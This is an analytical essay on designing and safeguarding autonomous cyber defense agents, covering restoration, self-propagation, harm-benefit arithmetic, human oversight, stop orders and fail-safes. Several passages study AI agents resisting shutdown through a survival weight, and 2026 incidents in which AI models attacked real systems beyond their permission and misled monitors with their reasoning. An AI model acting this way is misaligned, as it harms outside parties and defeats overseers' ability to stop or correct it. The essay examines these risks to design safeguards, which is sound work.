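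### Repairing and restoring the agent

The agent has to detect any damage malware does to it. Kott and colleagues give it a sensing component that monitors the agent's memory, functions and running statistics, but malware able to alter the agent may also alter that component. A small checker in protected hardware would be harder for malware to defeat, and it could reload the agent from a clean copy that ordinary software can't change.

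Restoring the agent from a clean copy also restores the flaw that let the malware in, so the malware can attack again the same way. The agent also loses everything it has learned since installation, including the evidence of the attack. Keeping that evidence in a separate log would help if the restored agent treated the log's entries as possibly false, because the malware may have written some of them.

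If the checker can't be sure of noticing every attack, it can restore the agent at regular intervals, as the defender does in the game FlipIt. Suppose that a restoration takes *r* seconds and that the malware, which survives it, needs *T* seconds on average to disable the fresh copy. With an interval of τ seconds that is short compared with *T*, the agent is out of action for a share of the time of roughly

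*r*/τ + τ/(2*T*)

The first part is time spent restoring, and the second is time spent disabled. The total is smallest when

τ = √(2*rT*)

If restoration takes 5 seconds and the malware needs an hour, the best interval is about 190 seconds, and the agent is out of action about 5% of the time. The agent would also lose its working state about every three minutes, so it could not carry out long plans unless another component kept track of them. A fixed schedule would let the malware strike during each restoration, so the intervals should vary randomly around the best value.

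### What hiding costs

Agents that keep silent to stay hidden can't share the kind of early warning that saved the radio in the maintenance example. A sensible rule would weigh the value of a message against the chance of discovery. An agent that has just blocked the malware has already revealed itself, so calling for help adds little risk, whereas the same call could expose an agent that is still watching quietly.

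Intelligence also makes an agent easier to find. Kott and colleagues list the agent's memory, processing and communication needs as risks to its stealth. The 14-billion-parameter language model that Gao, Hammar and Li used for planning needs about 28 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter. Malware on the same computer would almost certainly detect that much memory use. Running the agent on a separate processor would hide it, but would add weight, power use and cooling needs that a truck can accommodate more easily than a small drone.

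Théron and Kott warn that friendly security software could endanger the agent. This is plausible because an agent that conceals itself, intercepts traffic and resists deletion behaves much like the malware that such software looks for. Kott and colleagues would have the agent do the antivirus work itself where it can, and communicate with any separate product already on the device. The owners could also put the agent on a list of permitted programs, but malware could read the list to learn that the agent was there, or impersonate the agent to get the same protection. Checking a cryptographic signature instead of a file name would stop most impostors, but it would not hide the agent's entry on the list.

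The agent's checks for virtual machines and debuggers, meant to foil enemy analysts, can also interfere with testing, because the agent's own testers use the same tools. If the agent behaved differently whenever it detected them, good laboratory results would be weak evidence of how it would behave in the field. Builders could reduce the problem by having the agent lock away its keys and other secrets when it detects these tools but make decisions as usual.

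### Self-propagation and "good viruses"

An agent could also survive by copying itself to another computer. Release 2.0 allows this only under "exceptional and well-specified conditions of military necessity", and only between friendly computers. It doesn't specify those conditions, and its one worked example, in which Blue-17 overwrites its peer Blue-23, doesn't explain why that case is exceptional.

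Software that spreads obviously appeals to armed forces. In *Malware is Called Malicious for a Reason*, a paper on the risks of weaponizing code, Cobb and Lee (2014) call the allure of malware understandable because it could infiltrate and disrupt systems. The idea of a "good virus", which would spread to repair computers or remove other viruses, is much older. The usual objections are that such a virus changes computers without their owners' permission, uses their resources, spreads beyond its targets, and is very hard to recall if it contains a mistake. Kott and colleagues cite antivirus researcher Igor Muttik's 2008 talk on the risks, given at the hacker conference DEF CON, as representative of this criticism.

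They reply that the criticism doesn't apply to their agent. They argue that it isn't a virus because it copies itself only under explicit conditions and only to authorized, cooperative nodes. They add that it would serve only in military environments, where they would accept the risk for the same reason they accept the risk of destructive action.

The first argument answers the objection about permission, since an armed force may install what it likes on its own computers, but not the objection about mistakes. An error in the rule for copying would spread with the agent. Suppose an agent wrongly concludes that the conditions hold on 2% of friendly devices. If it encounters 40 such devices, it makes 0.8 unwanted copies on average. If every copy does the same, one agent becomes five on average before the copying stops. With 60 devices, each agent makes 1.2 copies on average, and their number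 can grow without limit. Forbidding copies to copy themselves would prevent this growth, and that condition is far simpler to check than military necessity.

The second argument is weaker than it sounds, because war can justify accepting a risk but doesn't make it smaller. An agent that clogged a tactical network in combat could itself cause deaths. Kott's 2023 chapter repeats only the argument about authorized nodes. That is reasonable because the chapter also covers civilian systems, and the military argument can't apply to something like a family car.

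The reply fails most clearly when the enemy controls some of the authorized nodes, which the group assumed from the start. Such a node still counts as authorized, and the malware on it can appear cooperative, accept a copy of the agent, and take it apart. If 5% of friendly nodes are compromised and an agent copies itself to 20 of them at random, the chance that at least one copy reaches the enemy is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The real chance could be higher, because an agent has most reason to copy itself to computers that already seem to be in trouble. Malware on an authorized node can also send out altered agents.

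The scenario's designers recognize some of this danger. They mention the Morris worm, which spread out of control across the early internet in 1988, and Stuxnet, which attacked Iran's nuclear program and also reached computers elsewhere. Besides the consent of several nodes, they suggest boundary rules that would remove or destroy an agent found outside its intended network. They say the effects of these controls need more research. Boundary rules should work well against an uncompromised agent that has strayed, but an enemy who has altered an agent can delete its rules. An enemy who could make a friendly network look foreign could also use the rules to make working agents destroy themselves.

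The case for self-propagation is strongest when a friendly device has lost its agent, no person can reach the device, and a neighboring agent has a link to it. Even then, the neighboring agent could signal the device to reload a clean copy from its own protected storage, which would restore the defense without sending program code over the network. If every device had such storage, builders could probably do without self-propagation.

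### Survival as a means or a goal

Kott calls self-defense and self-preservation a key responsibility of the agent. This could mean that the agent should survive because the platform needs a defender, or that survival is itself one of the agent's goals. Both readings imply the same behavior against malware, but they can imply different behavior when the agent's own side wants it to stop.

Suppose that an agent is slowing down a vehicle's radio in combat, and the controller orders it to shut down. The mission has a 90% chance of success with the agent off and a 70% chance with it on. If only the mission counts, the agent obeys. But if survival has a weight of *w* and the mission has a weight of 1 − *w*, obeying scores 0.9(1 − *w*) and ignoring the order scores 0.7(1 − *w*) + *w*. The agent then does better by ignoring the order whenever *w* is more than one-sixth. A designer might well choose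 such a weight just to make the agent fight hard against malware.

Leaving survival out of the goals doesn't solve the whole problem. If the agent wrongly estimated that the mission had a 95% chance of success with its help, it would still ignore an order to stop. The controller may know something the agent doesn't, such as that the radio matters more than usual in the next ten minutes. So once the agent has established that the order is genuine, the rules should remove every plan that disobeys it before scoring begins, instead of treating the order as one more factor to weigh. Survival would still matter in choosing among the remaining plans.

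Learning can bring the problem back. If an agent earns points for every minute the platform is healthy, but none after it shuts down, it will learn that shutting down loses points. The designers' simplest example score has the opposite flaw. It only subtracts points for signs of enemy activity, so an agent whose scoring stopped at shutdown would do best by shutting down at once. Scoring the platform's condition for the whole mission, whether or not the agent is running, would remove both incentives, although the agent could still overestimate its own usefulness. Kott and colleagues leave open how far an agent should be able to change its goals through learning.

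Recent AI experiments bear on this distinction only indirectly. In a 2026 experiment by Air and colleagues, a language model copied itself across four servers, but the researchers did not test whether a model would copy itself to evade an order to stop. An agent built on such a model would need that test, because a model that can reload and copy itself already has the means to keep running after such an order.

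The design offers some protection because the agent's reports can help reveal that it has begun to put itself first, and supervisors can then adjust its goals. But a captured agent can send false reports, and a hidden agent may have to stay silent for long periods.

Self-destruction, the other safeguard, is supposed to be a last resort, yet the boundary rules can make it mandatory as soon as the agent finds itself outside its network. Kott and colleagues list as research questions when and how fail-safe operation should happen, and how and why anyone should overrule an agent's goals. They don't say who may trigger self-destruction, whether the agent should first save its records, or what would defend the platform afterwards. If malware can create the conditions that trigger self-destruction, it can destroy the agent without finding it. Requiring confirmation from a separate hardware component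 would make this harder. That component could also shut down an agent that malware had captured and prevented from destroying itself.

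## Limiting the harm the agent does to its own side

An agent can badly damage the platform it defends even if no malware has captured it and it obeys every order. It has administrator rights, so it can stop any program, delete any file and close any connection on its computer. Kott compares it to a robot that "by necessity, must be given a chain saw". How much harm it does depends on when it chooses to act and on the safeguards that keep a bad choice from damaging the platform.

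### How a defender breaks what it protects

Many accidents would begin with a false alarm, in which the agent mistakes a legitimate program or message for a hostile one. In discussing the 28-second scenario, Kott and colleagues warn that a false alarm can block a communication the mission depends on. The agent may also slow the network or disconnect friendly devices from it.

The agent can do harm even when an alarm is correct, because its remedy often affects more than the malware. If malware is hidden in a software library that several friendly programs share, deleting the library stops them all. An integrity check may also mistake an emergency patch for tampering, and the agent would then restore the older, vulnerable file. Moving a service to a different network port confuses an intruder but also cuts off any friendly program that still calls the old port. If the agent stalled while legitimate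 traffic was passing through it for inspection, every service that relied on that traffic would stall too.

Disconnecting some computers does more harm than deleting their software. In the architecture's example vehicle, the vehicle management system contains the autopilot, which gets the vehicle's position from a navigation system. The agents in the maintenance example isolated their systems while the vehicle was parked, so little could go wrong. If the agents on a drone did the same in flight, the autopilot would lose its position data.

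The damage can also reach equipment that seems unrelated. In the designers' planning example, a weapon depends on the suspect radio, so the crew would lose both because of one altered file and one unfamiliar transmission, either of which might have had an innocent cause.

### When acting is worth the damage

The designers' defense is that the enemy may do worse if the agent holds back. Kott extends the argument to civilian systems, and admits that it is not a fully comforting answer. As arithmetic, the decision needs four numbers:

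- *p*, the probability that the attack is real
- *L*, the loss if the attack is real and the agent does nothing
- *e*, the share of that loss the action would avert
- *C*, the harm the action itself does

If the agent does nothing, the average loss is *p* × *L*. If it acts, it does the harm *C* and still suffers whatever part of the attack it fails to stop, for an average loss of *C* + *p* × (1 − *e*) × *L*. Acting is better when

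*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*

If *L* is 100, *e* is 0.8 and *C* is 20, the agent should act only if *p* is above 20/80, or 0.25.

The designers' argument compares *L* with *C* but leaves out the probability that the attack is happening and the probability that the action would stop it. Even a terrible attack justifies very little if either probability is low. The argument also relies on war making *L* large, but war makes *C* larger too. Losing a radio for ten minutes is a nuisance at a base but may be fatal under fire. If combat multiplied both *L* and *C* by ten, the threshold would stay at 0.25. It falls only when combat increases *L* by a larger factor than *C*.

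The agent may also harm people the malware never threatened, such as a neighboring unit that relies on the vehicle to relay its messages, or civilians near a truck whose steering fails. A builder who counts only damage to the platform will set *C* too low.

### What an alarm is worth

Even a good detector can produce alarms that are mostly false. Suppose that one event in 10,000 is hostile, and that the detector catches 99% of hostile events and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of a million events, 100 are hostile, and 99 of them set off the alarm. So do about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless events. The probability that any one alarm is real is

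99 / (99 + 1,000) ≈ 0.09

Deleting the suspect program would avert an average loss of 0.09 × 0.8 × 100, or 7.2, but do harm of 20, so the agent shouldn't delete it. Isolating the program has a *C* of only 5. It probably averts a smaller share of the loss than deletion, since the malware stays on the machine, but it is still worthwhile if that share is more than about 56%.

The table compares three responses. The net benefit is the average loss averted minus the harm done, and all the figures are invented.

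| Response | Share of loss averted (*e*) | Harm done (*C*) | Better than nothing if *p* exceeds | Net benefit at *p* = 0.09 | Net benefit at *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the program | 0.6 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.4 | 49 |
| Delete the program | 0.8 | 20 | 0.25 | −12.8 | 52 |
| Shut down the computer | 0.95 | 60 | 0.63 | −51.5 | 25.5 |

Deletion beats doing nothing once *p* exceeds 0.25, but it beats isolation only above 0.75. Shutting down the computer is never the best choice with these figures, even if the attack is certain. An agent that took the first action to pass the test would do much unnecessary damage. The architecture's urgent mode, in which the agent takes one of the first plans it receives, makes this mistake more likely.

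Checking again before acting helps. If an independent second check confirms 90% of real attacks and only 5% of false alarms, the probability *p* that a confirmed alarm is real is 0.64. At that probability, deletion is better than doing nothing, but isolation is still better than deletion.

The result also depends heavily on how common attacks are. If one event in a hundred is hostile, 91% of the same detector's alarms are correct. If one in a million is hostile, only 0.1% are correct, and even isolation does more harm than good. An agent built on the NATO group's assumption that malware is already aboard would assume a high attack rate, so on a clean vehicle it would greatly overestimate the chance that an alarm is real.

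### Where the numbers would come from

In *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent*, Ligo, Kott and Linkov (2021) are skeptical of the estimates that such a calculation needs. Experts who judge how likely an attack is, and how much damage it would do, tend to be overconfident and to stay too close to the first figure they consider. Training can correct this, but it is unclear how long the correction lasts. Ligo and colleagues see expert estimates as a possible first step, to be updated with measurements. The agent's own logs could supply some of those measurements.

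*C* is hard to estimate because it depends on which systems rely on which others. In one power-grid study that Ligo and colleagues describe, mapping these dependencies by hand was too expensive, so the project built a tool to identify them from network traffic. The results were promising for the power grid, but a military study found such tools unreliable. Traffic also shows only the dependencies in use at the time. If a weapon contacts the radio's computer only when it fires, the tool would not detect that dependency until the crew tried to shoot.

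*L* is no easier, because technical damage is a poor guide to how much the mission is harmed. In the military study's simulations, one attack cut system performance by half without significantly affecting mission measures such as the number of flights. An agent that judged this attack by the slowdown would have overreacted.

Moderate estimation errors can change the decision. If the true *C* of deletion is between 10 and 40 (half to double the estimate of 20), the threshold for choosing deletion over doing nothing is between 0.125 and 0.5. A cautious builder would use the higher threshold for actions that are hard to reverse.

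### Safeguards on each action

Rules of engagement can forbid an action even when the agent calculates that it is the best option. For example, they might bar the agent from stopping the steering software while the vehicle is moving. But nobody can foresee every situation, and many rules depend on facts the agent has to judge. A rule that allows deletion only above 75% confidence does little to restrain an overconfident agent. A rule about movement depends on a speed reading, which malware may falsify. If the rules list programs the agent may never touch, malware can also use that list to choose where to hide. A better rule for vital programs would let the agent restart them from a clean copy or hand their work to a backup, but never simply stop them.

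A rule that confines destructive action to the agent's own computer keeps a faulty agent from directly damaging other computers, but actions the rule allows can still cause harm elsewhere. An agent that shuts down its own computer's radio obeys the rule even if a weapon on another computer fails as a result.

Atomic (all-or-nothing) actions prevent the damage a half-finished step could cause, but a plan with several steps can still be interrupted between them. If the power fails after the agent removes an infected driver and before it installs a clean one, the device won't work, even though each action is valid on its own. Combining the steps into one atomic action would solve this if the computer had room for both drivers. Atomicity also doesn't prevent harm when the agent chooses the wrong action and completes it.

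Effects monitoring should catch some of those mistakes. Kott and colleagues want it to check the components that the agent expects its action to affect, but unexpected side effects tend to appear elsewhere. Since the agent doesn't monitor physical behavior, it could also record a successful cleanup while the vehicle drifted off course. Some damage stays hidden until someone tries to use the broken equipment. The monitor also stops working if the action crashes the computer it runs on.

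Network engineers face a similar problem when they change the settings of a distant router, since a mistake could lock them out. Some routers therefore return to their old settings unless the engineer confirms the new ones within a few minutes. After the agent makes a change, a timer in separate hardware could likewise restore the previous state unless the platform's control system reported that it was still working.

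Before deleting a program, the agent can move it to a sandbox, where it can run without affecting anything else. The agent can also check whether any critical services depend on the program, as Kott and colleagues suggest. Sandbox tests can be misleading, because malware may detect the sandbox and do nothing harmful there, while a legitimate program that can't reach its sensors may fail in odd ways and look malicious. The platform also has to operate without the program during the test, so sandboxing has its own *C*.

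The ability to undo an action may be worth more than a better detector. If quarantining a program instead of deleting it reduced the average harm from 20 to 7, the threshold would fall from 0.25 to just under 0.09, and the agent could act on a single alarm. To justify deletion on a single alarm, a builder would have to cut the detector's false alarms by about 70%. But the agent can't undo a mistake until someone or something notices it, and restoring the radio later doesn't deliver the warning that failed to get through. Malware could also try to free itself from quarantine by triggering the undo function, and undoing a change usually requires that the computer can still start.

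### One mistake across a whole fleet

In July 2024, millions of Windows computers failed to start because of a fault in their security software. The US company CrowdStrike had sent new detection data to its Falcon program, which watches for intruders from within the kernel, the core of Windows. CrowdStrike later found that the new data called for 21 inputs when the program supplied only 20. The program tried to read the missing input from memory outside the set it had been given, and Windows crashed. Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because they accepted any value for the 21st input.

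CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The crashes grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks. Many machines crashed at every restart before they could download the correction, so technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand.

The Falcon outage shows how far one fault spreads when the same privileged software runs everywhere. It doesn't show how often an agent would make bad decisions, because Falcon didn't misjudge an attack and no enemy was involved. The effects could be worse on a tactical network, where a vehicle might receive the faulty update and then lose its link before the correction arrived, with no technician within reach. Running the agent outside the operating system could let it survive a Windows crash and repair the damage,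 but a fault in the hypervisor could still bring down every virtual machine on the computer.

Identical agents can spread a bad decision in the same way. Suppose that each of 200 vehicles has a 1% chance per day of wrongly shutting down its own radio. If the mistakes are independent, the force loses two radios a day on average, and the chance of losing ten or more in a day is less than one in 10,000. If all the agents share a flaw and receive the same data, the force loses no radios on 99% of days and all 200 on the rest. The average is still two a day, so a rule based on average loss doesn't distinguish the two cases. A commander would consider the second case worse, because a force can work around two silent vehicles but may not be able to fight with every vehicle silent. For actions that many agents might take at once, *C* therefore has to include the harm from a simultaneous failure.

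An enemy could also trigger the failure deliberately. With a captured copy of the agent, the enemy could test inputs until it found a harmless one that made the agent do damage. For example, the enemy could put one of the FAST-D detector's byte patterns in a file that friendly units routinely share, such as a weather report. Every agent that inspected the file might then block the channel it came through, even with no malware running on the vehicles.

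Sending each update to a few vehicles first would limit the damage from a faulty one, and CrowdStrike adopted staged releases after the outage. But the remaining vehicles would wait longer for protection against a new attack. Agents with different detection methods would be less likely to fail together, although each method would need its own testing.

Agents with a working link could also pause before a drastic action if an unusual number of their peers had just taken the same one. But a real attack might strike many vehicles at once, so pausing every action would help the enemy. It would be safer to pause only actions that are hard to reverse and let the agents keep isolating suspect programs.

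### Agents that misjudged where they were

The rule about an agent's own computer works only if the agent can identify that computer, and the boundary rules for stray agents work only if it can identify its own network. In 2026, AI models that reasoned much better than those available to the designers made serious mistakes about where they were and what they were allowed to touch.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Each model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. Each model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

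| Model | What it did | What it took its targets to be | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious code in a public software library; 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one to enter a security company's database | Part of a simulated internet | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Lost its assigned target and broke into a neighboring system | Part of a sealed copy of the internet | It recognized a real company and stopped |
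| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, downloading and deleting user data | A real system that belonged to the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took over an outside machine and read someone's personal information | Part of the exercise | It used up its computing allowance |

The models had plenty of evidence that they were on the real internet. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly judged the systems to be real for only 1% of its actions. Anthropic also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. It then acknowledged 88% of the time, up from 11%, that the target might be real,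 but it was about as likely as before to act outside the test. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the code by its original route, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated place to publish instead.

This is dangerous for an agent that weighs harm against benefit. If it concludes that it is in an exercise, it may set *C* at zero, and the rule then favors any action with some chance of helping. Anthropic suspects that training in simulations inclines models to assume they are in one when they are unsure. A cyber defense agent would probably also learn most of its skills in simulations.

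Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real but continued, assuming it had permission because it could reach the company's website from the test network. In reruns, adding a registration record that showed a long-established business barely changed how often the model continued. A banner forbidding access reduced the rate from 69% to 23%, and an explicit note from the operator reduced it to zero. An agent therefore needs a list of the systems it is allowed to access, because being able to reach a computer doesn't show that it has permission.

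A language model can become less likely to follow explicit limits as it works. When a reminder of the permitted targets was the last thing Mythos 5 had read, it stopped 90% of the time, but when it had taken three steps of its own work since the reminder, it stopped only 40% of the time. If the agent runs on a language model, giving it the rules of engagement once before a mission would be a weak safeguard. Software outside the model would have to check every action against those rules.

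The models also needed a working way to quit. The early Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It tried to end the task, but the command didn't work, and it tried seven more times during the session. In reruns, Anthropic gave the research model a way to quit without penalty, and the model always used it within four steps of finding its target gone. An agent whose fail-safe mode doesn't work, or is scored as a failure, may keep looking for something to attack.

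A separate monitor can catch some of this harm, but the agent's explanations may mislead it. One of Anthropic's monitors would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. When the monitor saw only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. For the research model, though, the monitor detected the harm only because the model had described it. Running the monitor both with and without the agent's reasoning, and responding to an alarm from either version, would cover both cases but would produce more false alarms.

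These results may not apply directly to a defender on a vehicle, because the models had orders to attack, ran without their usual safeguards, and in several cases faced a task they could no longer complete. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other incident as severe. In a simulated version of the test, newer models took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5, and only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models improved because of better training or because they recognize tests. If they mainly recognize tests, the improvement is weak evidence of how they would behave on a battlefield.

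Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents, but isolation can fail. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that several OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that they reached systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Some tasks also require a connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions on the internet after the AI Security Institute had deliberately given it access.

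Builders can still enforce some limits regardless of what the agent believes. A network switch on the vehicle could refuse administrator commands from one computer to another, which would enforce the rule about the agent's own computer. A key locked in the platform's hardware could be required to start the agent, so a stray copy wouldn't run anywhere else, but damage to that hardware would then disable the agent. Neither device can prevent a bad deletion on the agent's own computer, so the platform still depends there on how well the agent judges its alarms and how much of its work somebody can undo.

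## Keeping the agent under human command and within the law

A person who sees the agent making a mistake needs a way to stop it. Kott and colleagues say the controller will be able to observe the agent fully, direct it, modify its actions and even update its software. But they concede that such control will often be impossible, because the jamming and radio silence that justify using the agent also cut it off from its controller.

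Some of these powers would fail before others. A stop order fits into a few dozen bytes, so it may get through on a link that works for only a second. Full observation needs a steady stream of logs, and a software update may be many megabytes. On a poor link, the controller may still be able to stop the agent but unable to tell whether it should.

The architecture is also inconsistent about who controls the agent. Its introduction allows either a human or an automated C2 node, but its control requirement mentions only a human. An automated node could reply within the few seconds available against fast malware, but an agent taking orders from it would not be under human control.

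### Whether to intervene during a fight

*Autonomous Cyber Defense Introduces Risk* (Ligo, Kott and Linkov, 2021) starts from the premise that manually operated defenses may be too slow for large attacks. For the same reason, Kott concludes that people should shape the agent before it runs, by choosing its goals, decision rules and training data, and by testing it. Once it is running, they can adjust its goals and constraints or give it new examples to learn from, without taking it offline. According to Kott's summary, the risk management chapter of the 2023 book also argues that intervening in real time may increase the harm.

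Adjusting the agent's constraints can amount to intervening. If the agent is about to shut down a radio and a supervisor sends a new rule that forbids the shutdown, the rule works as a veto. Kott wants supervisors to make such changes deliberately, which in practice means between fights.

Others want people closer to the decision. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026), a policy paper focused on power grids, calls for autonomy within limits based on human judgment, with explicit thresholds at which the system must bring in a person. *Autonomous Cyber Defense*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, also recommends that governments set thresholds for authorization. Even Kott's book has a chapter on human interaction in which operators oversee, approve or modify the agent's actions when conditions permit.

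Whether a supervisor helps depends on how often the agent is wrong and how well the supervisor can tell. Let *q* be the chance that the agent's chosen action is a mistake, *h* the chance that the supervisor blocks a mistaken action, and *f* the chance that the supervisor blocks a correct one. If a mistake does harm *B* and blocking a correct action does harm *G*, supervision is worthwhile when

*q* × *h* × *B* > (1 − *q*) × *f* × *G*

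The table uses invented figures and sets both *B* and *G* at 100.

| Supervisor and agent | *q* | *h* | *f* | Harm prevented | Harm caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried analyst, good agent | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 19 |
| Hurried analyst, poor agent | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 24 | 12 |
| Analyst who steps in only with facts the agent lacks, good agent | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.005 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Kott's argument applies when the analyst is hurried and the agent is rarely wrong, but nobody has yet shown that an agent of this kind is that reliable in combat. Even a good agent benefits from a supervisor who almost never interferes but may know something it doesn't, for example that the "malware" is an emergency patch a technician installed ten minutes ago. A sensible rule would therefore restrict the grounds for intervening rather than forbid it.

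### The self-driving car

Kott argues against human intervention by comparing the agent to a self-driving car. When a pedestrian steps in front of the car, the passenger can grab the wheel or let the car avoid the collision. The passenger has driven less since buying the car and is probably less alert than the software, so Kott thinks it's better not to interfere. Kott thinks people are at an even greater disadvantage in cyber defense, because roads and cars were at least made for human drivers.

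The point about fading skill applies well to cyber defense, because an analyst whose agents handle all the routine intrusions will have little practice when a hard one comes.

Other parts of the analogy are weaker. A car has a second or two to react, whereas the AI-run intrusions that Anthropic timed took hours and included pauses. A passenger rarely knows anything about the road that the car doesn't, but a commander may know that the radio is about to carry a vital message. Pedestrians also don't study a car's software to learn how to make it crash, as an enemy might study an agent's. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, list this last difference among the limits of the comparison, and add that an enemy may also attack the logs and safeguards.

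Kang and colleagues nonetheless start from self-driving cars and recommend almost the opposite. Regulators let such a car drive itself only within an operational design domain, a set of conditions such as certain roads and weather. Kang and colleagues define a similar domain for a defensive agent in a security operations center, where analysts monitor an organization's network. The domain specifies which systems the agent may act on, when, around what kinds of data, and with which responses. In their example, the agent may isolate test machines by itself but needs two people's approval to isolate a service that customers use. If it can't tell whether maintenance is under way, it may only give advice.

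The agent is always in one of four states: advising, taking reversible actions, taking high-impact actions, or halted. For each state, the operators estimate

*P* = the probability that a qualified person could override the agent within a set time

Kang and colleagues measure human oversight from records of how quickly people acknowledged alerts, whether the override channel worked, and who was on call. These records let someone check the claim that a human is in the loop. A dashboard doesn't count as oversight if nobody can act on it in time. The framework has no field results, as they have only applied it to two hypothetical failures.

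On a jammed drone, *P* is zero. Kang and colleagues require advance authorization and human review within the time limit for high-impact actions, which would prohibit those actions on the platform the NATO group had most in mind. Kang and colleagues would narrow the agent's authority when no human can be reached, while the NATO group sees that situation as a reason to have an autonomous agent at all. An agent that may contain malware but not delete anything while out of contact would satisfy most of both demands. It would fail against malware it couldn't contain, and commanders would have to decide before the mission whether that risk is worse than the risk of a wrong deletion.

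### A stop order that may be forged

A forged shutdown order would be among the most useful messages an enemy could send. A digital signature prevents an enemy without the key from forging an order, but it does not prevent them from recording a genuine one and sending it again later. Each order therefore also needs a serial number and an expiry time. These measures do not help if the enemy has captured the C2 node that signs the orders.

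Kang and colleagues require at least two independent channels for halting the agent. On a crewed vehicle, these could be a signed radio message and a physical switch. Builders have to decide whether an order on one channel is enough to stop the agent or whether it must arrive on both. Suppose each channel works 80% of the time when its owners need it, and the enemy has a 1% chance of forging an order on it.

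| Rule | A genuine stop order works | A forged stop order works |
|---|---|---|
| Either channel is enough | 96% | 2% |
| Both channels must agree | 64% | 0.01% |

If the platform keeps some basic protection after the agent is halted, a forged halt order does limited damage, and an order over either channel should be enough. If halting leaves the platform defenseless, requiring both channels is more attractive, but the owners would then fail to stop a malfunctioning agent about a third of the time. It is usually better to improve the protection that remains after a halt than to make the agent harder to halt.

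The agent will also receive orders it can neither verify nor dismiss, perhaps because interference damaged part of the message. It could suspend irreversible actions for a minute while it asks for confirmation. An enemy could prolong this pause by sending a stream of damaged orders, so the agent should pause only once until it next hears from a verified controller.

### An order that cannot arrive

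A controller cannot stop an agent that is out of contact until the link returns. Builders can prepare for this by making the agent's authority expire. For example, the agent's permission to delete files might last six hours, and each verified message from the controller would renew it.

The permission should last long enough to survive failed renewals, but a longer permission also lets the agent act for longer after the controller wants it to stop. Suppose the controller tries to renew the permission every hour and each attempt has a 30% chance of getting through. If the permission lasts six hours, there is about a 12% chance (0.7⁶) that six attempts in a row will fail and the agent will lose its authority when nobody wanted to withdraw it. With a twelve-hour permission, the chance falls to about 1%. But if the controller decides to withdraw permission just after a renewal and jamming blocks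 the message, the agent can continue deleting files for up to twelve hours. For a mission under planned radio silence, commanders would have to grant permission for the whole mission before departure.

Authority that expires limits how long an agent can act on old orders and eventually disarms a stray copy, but it can't stop a bad action in the first minute. It also lets the enemy weaken the agent by jamming the link until the permission runs out. The enemy would gain less from jamming if the power to delete expired early and the power to isolate programs lasted much longer. The clock that measures the period has to be outside the agent, in hardware that malware can't reset, or a captured agent could extend its own authority.

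### What a fail-safe mode leaves running

When its authority runs out, the agent should enter its fail-safe mode. A safe state is less obvious for a computer that steers a vehicle or routes its messages than for a self-driving car, which can often pull over and stop.

Simply ending the agent's program could be the most dangerous choice, because it could cut off traffic that passes through the agent or leave a repair half finished. To halt safely, the agent must first finish or reverse its current action, then restore the normal route for traffic, leave existing quarantines in place, save the records, and only then give up its powers. Kang and colleagues add that a halt must reduce the agent's authority without opening new paths for an attacker. An emergency account that anyone can use after a halt would open such a path.

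The sequence takes time, and the agent remains active throughout. If the agent is being halted because malware has captured it, nobody should rely on it to carry out the sequence correctly. Separate hardware would have to cut off its access at once, and the crew would have to accept the disruption. The controller therefore needs two stop commands, one orderly and one immediate, and may choose the wrong one when rushed.

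A fail-safe mode also does nothing about harm the agent has already done, and it doesn't help if the agent misjudges its actions as safe. The Anthropic models that attacked outside systems had mostly concluded that they were still in an exercise. An outside trigger, such as a limit on how many programs the agent may stop in an hour, doesn't depend on the agent's judgment.

### Handing over to the remote center and back

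When the link returns, a remote center with better tools and more people may want to take over. This would require a handover protocol, which Kott doesn't supply. Without one, the center might reopen a connection that the agent has just closed, and each could mistake the other's actions for the malware's.

The unreliable link makes it hard for the agent to hand control back to the center safely. If the agent gives up control but its confirmation doesn't arrive, the center still thinks the agent is in charge, and nobody is defending the platform. Further confirmations don't solve the problem, because the last one can always be lost. This is known as the two generals problem, and it has no complete solution.

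A practical protocol lends control to the center for a short time:

1. The center asks for control.
2. The agent finishes or reverses its current action and sends a summary of what it has found, done and planned.
3. The agent grants the center control for 60 seconds, and the center renews it for as long as the link works.
4. If the renewals stop, the center sends no further commands after 50 seconds, and the agent resumes after 60.

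The ten-second gap allows for small differences between the two clocks. Each command also needs an expiry time, because a late command could otherwise take effect after the agent had resumed control. Under this arrangement, the platform can be without an active defender for up to a minute when the link drops. That is too long against malware that needs 40 seconds, so the agent should keep the power to isolate programs throughout and hand over control of only drastic actions.

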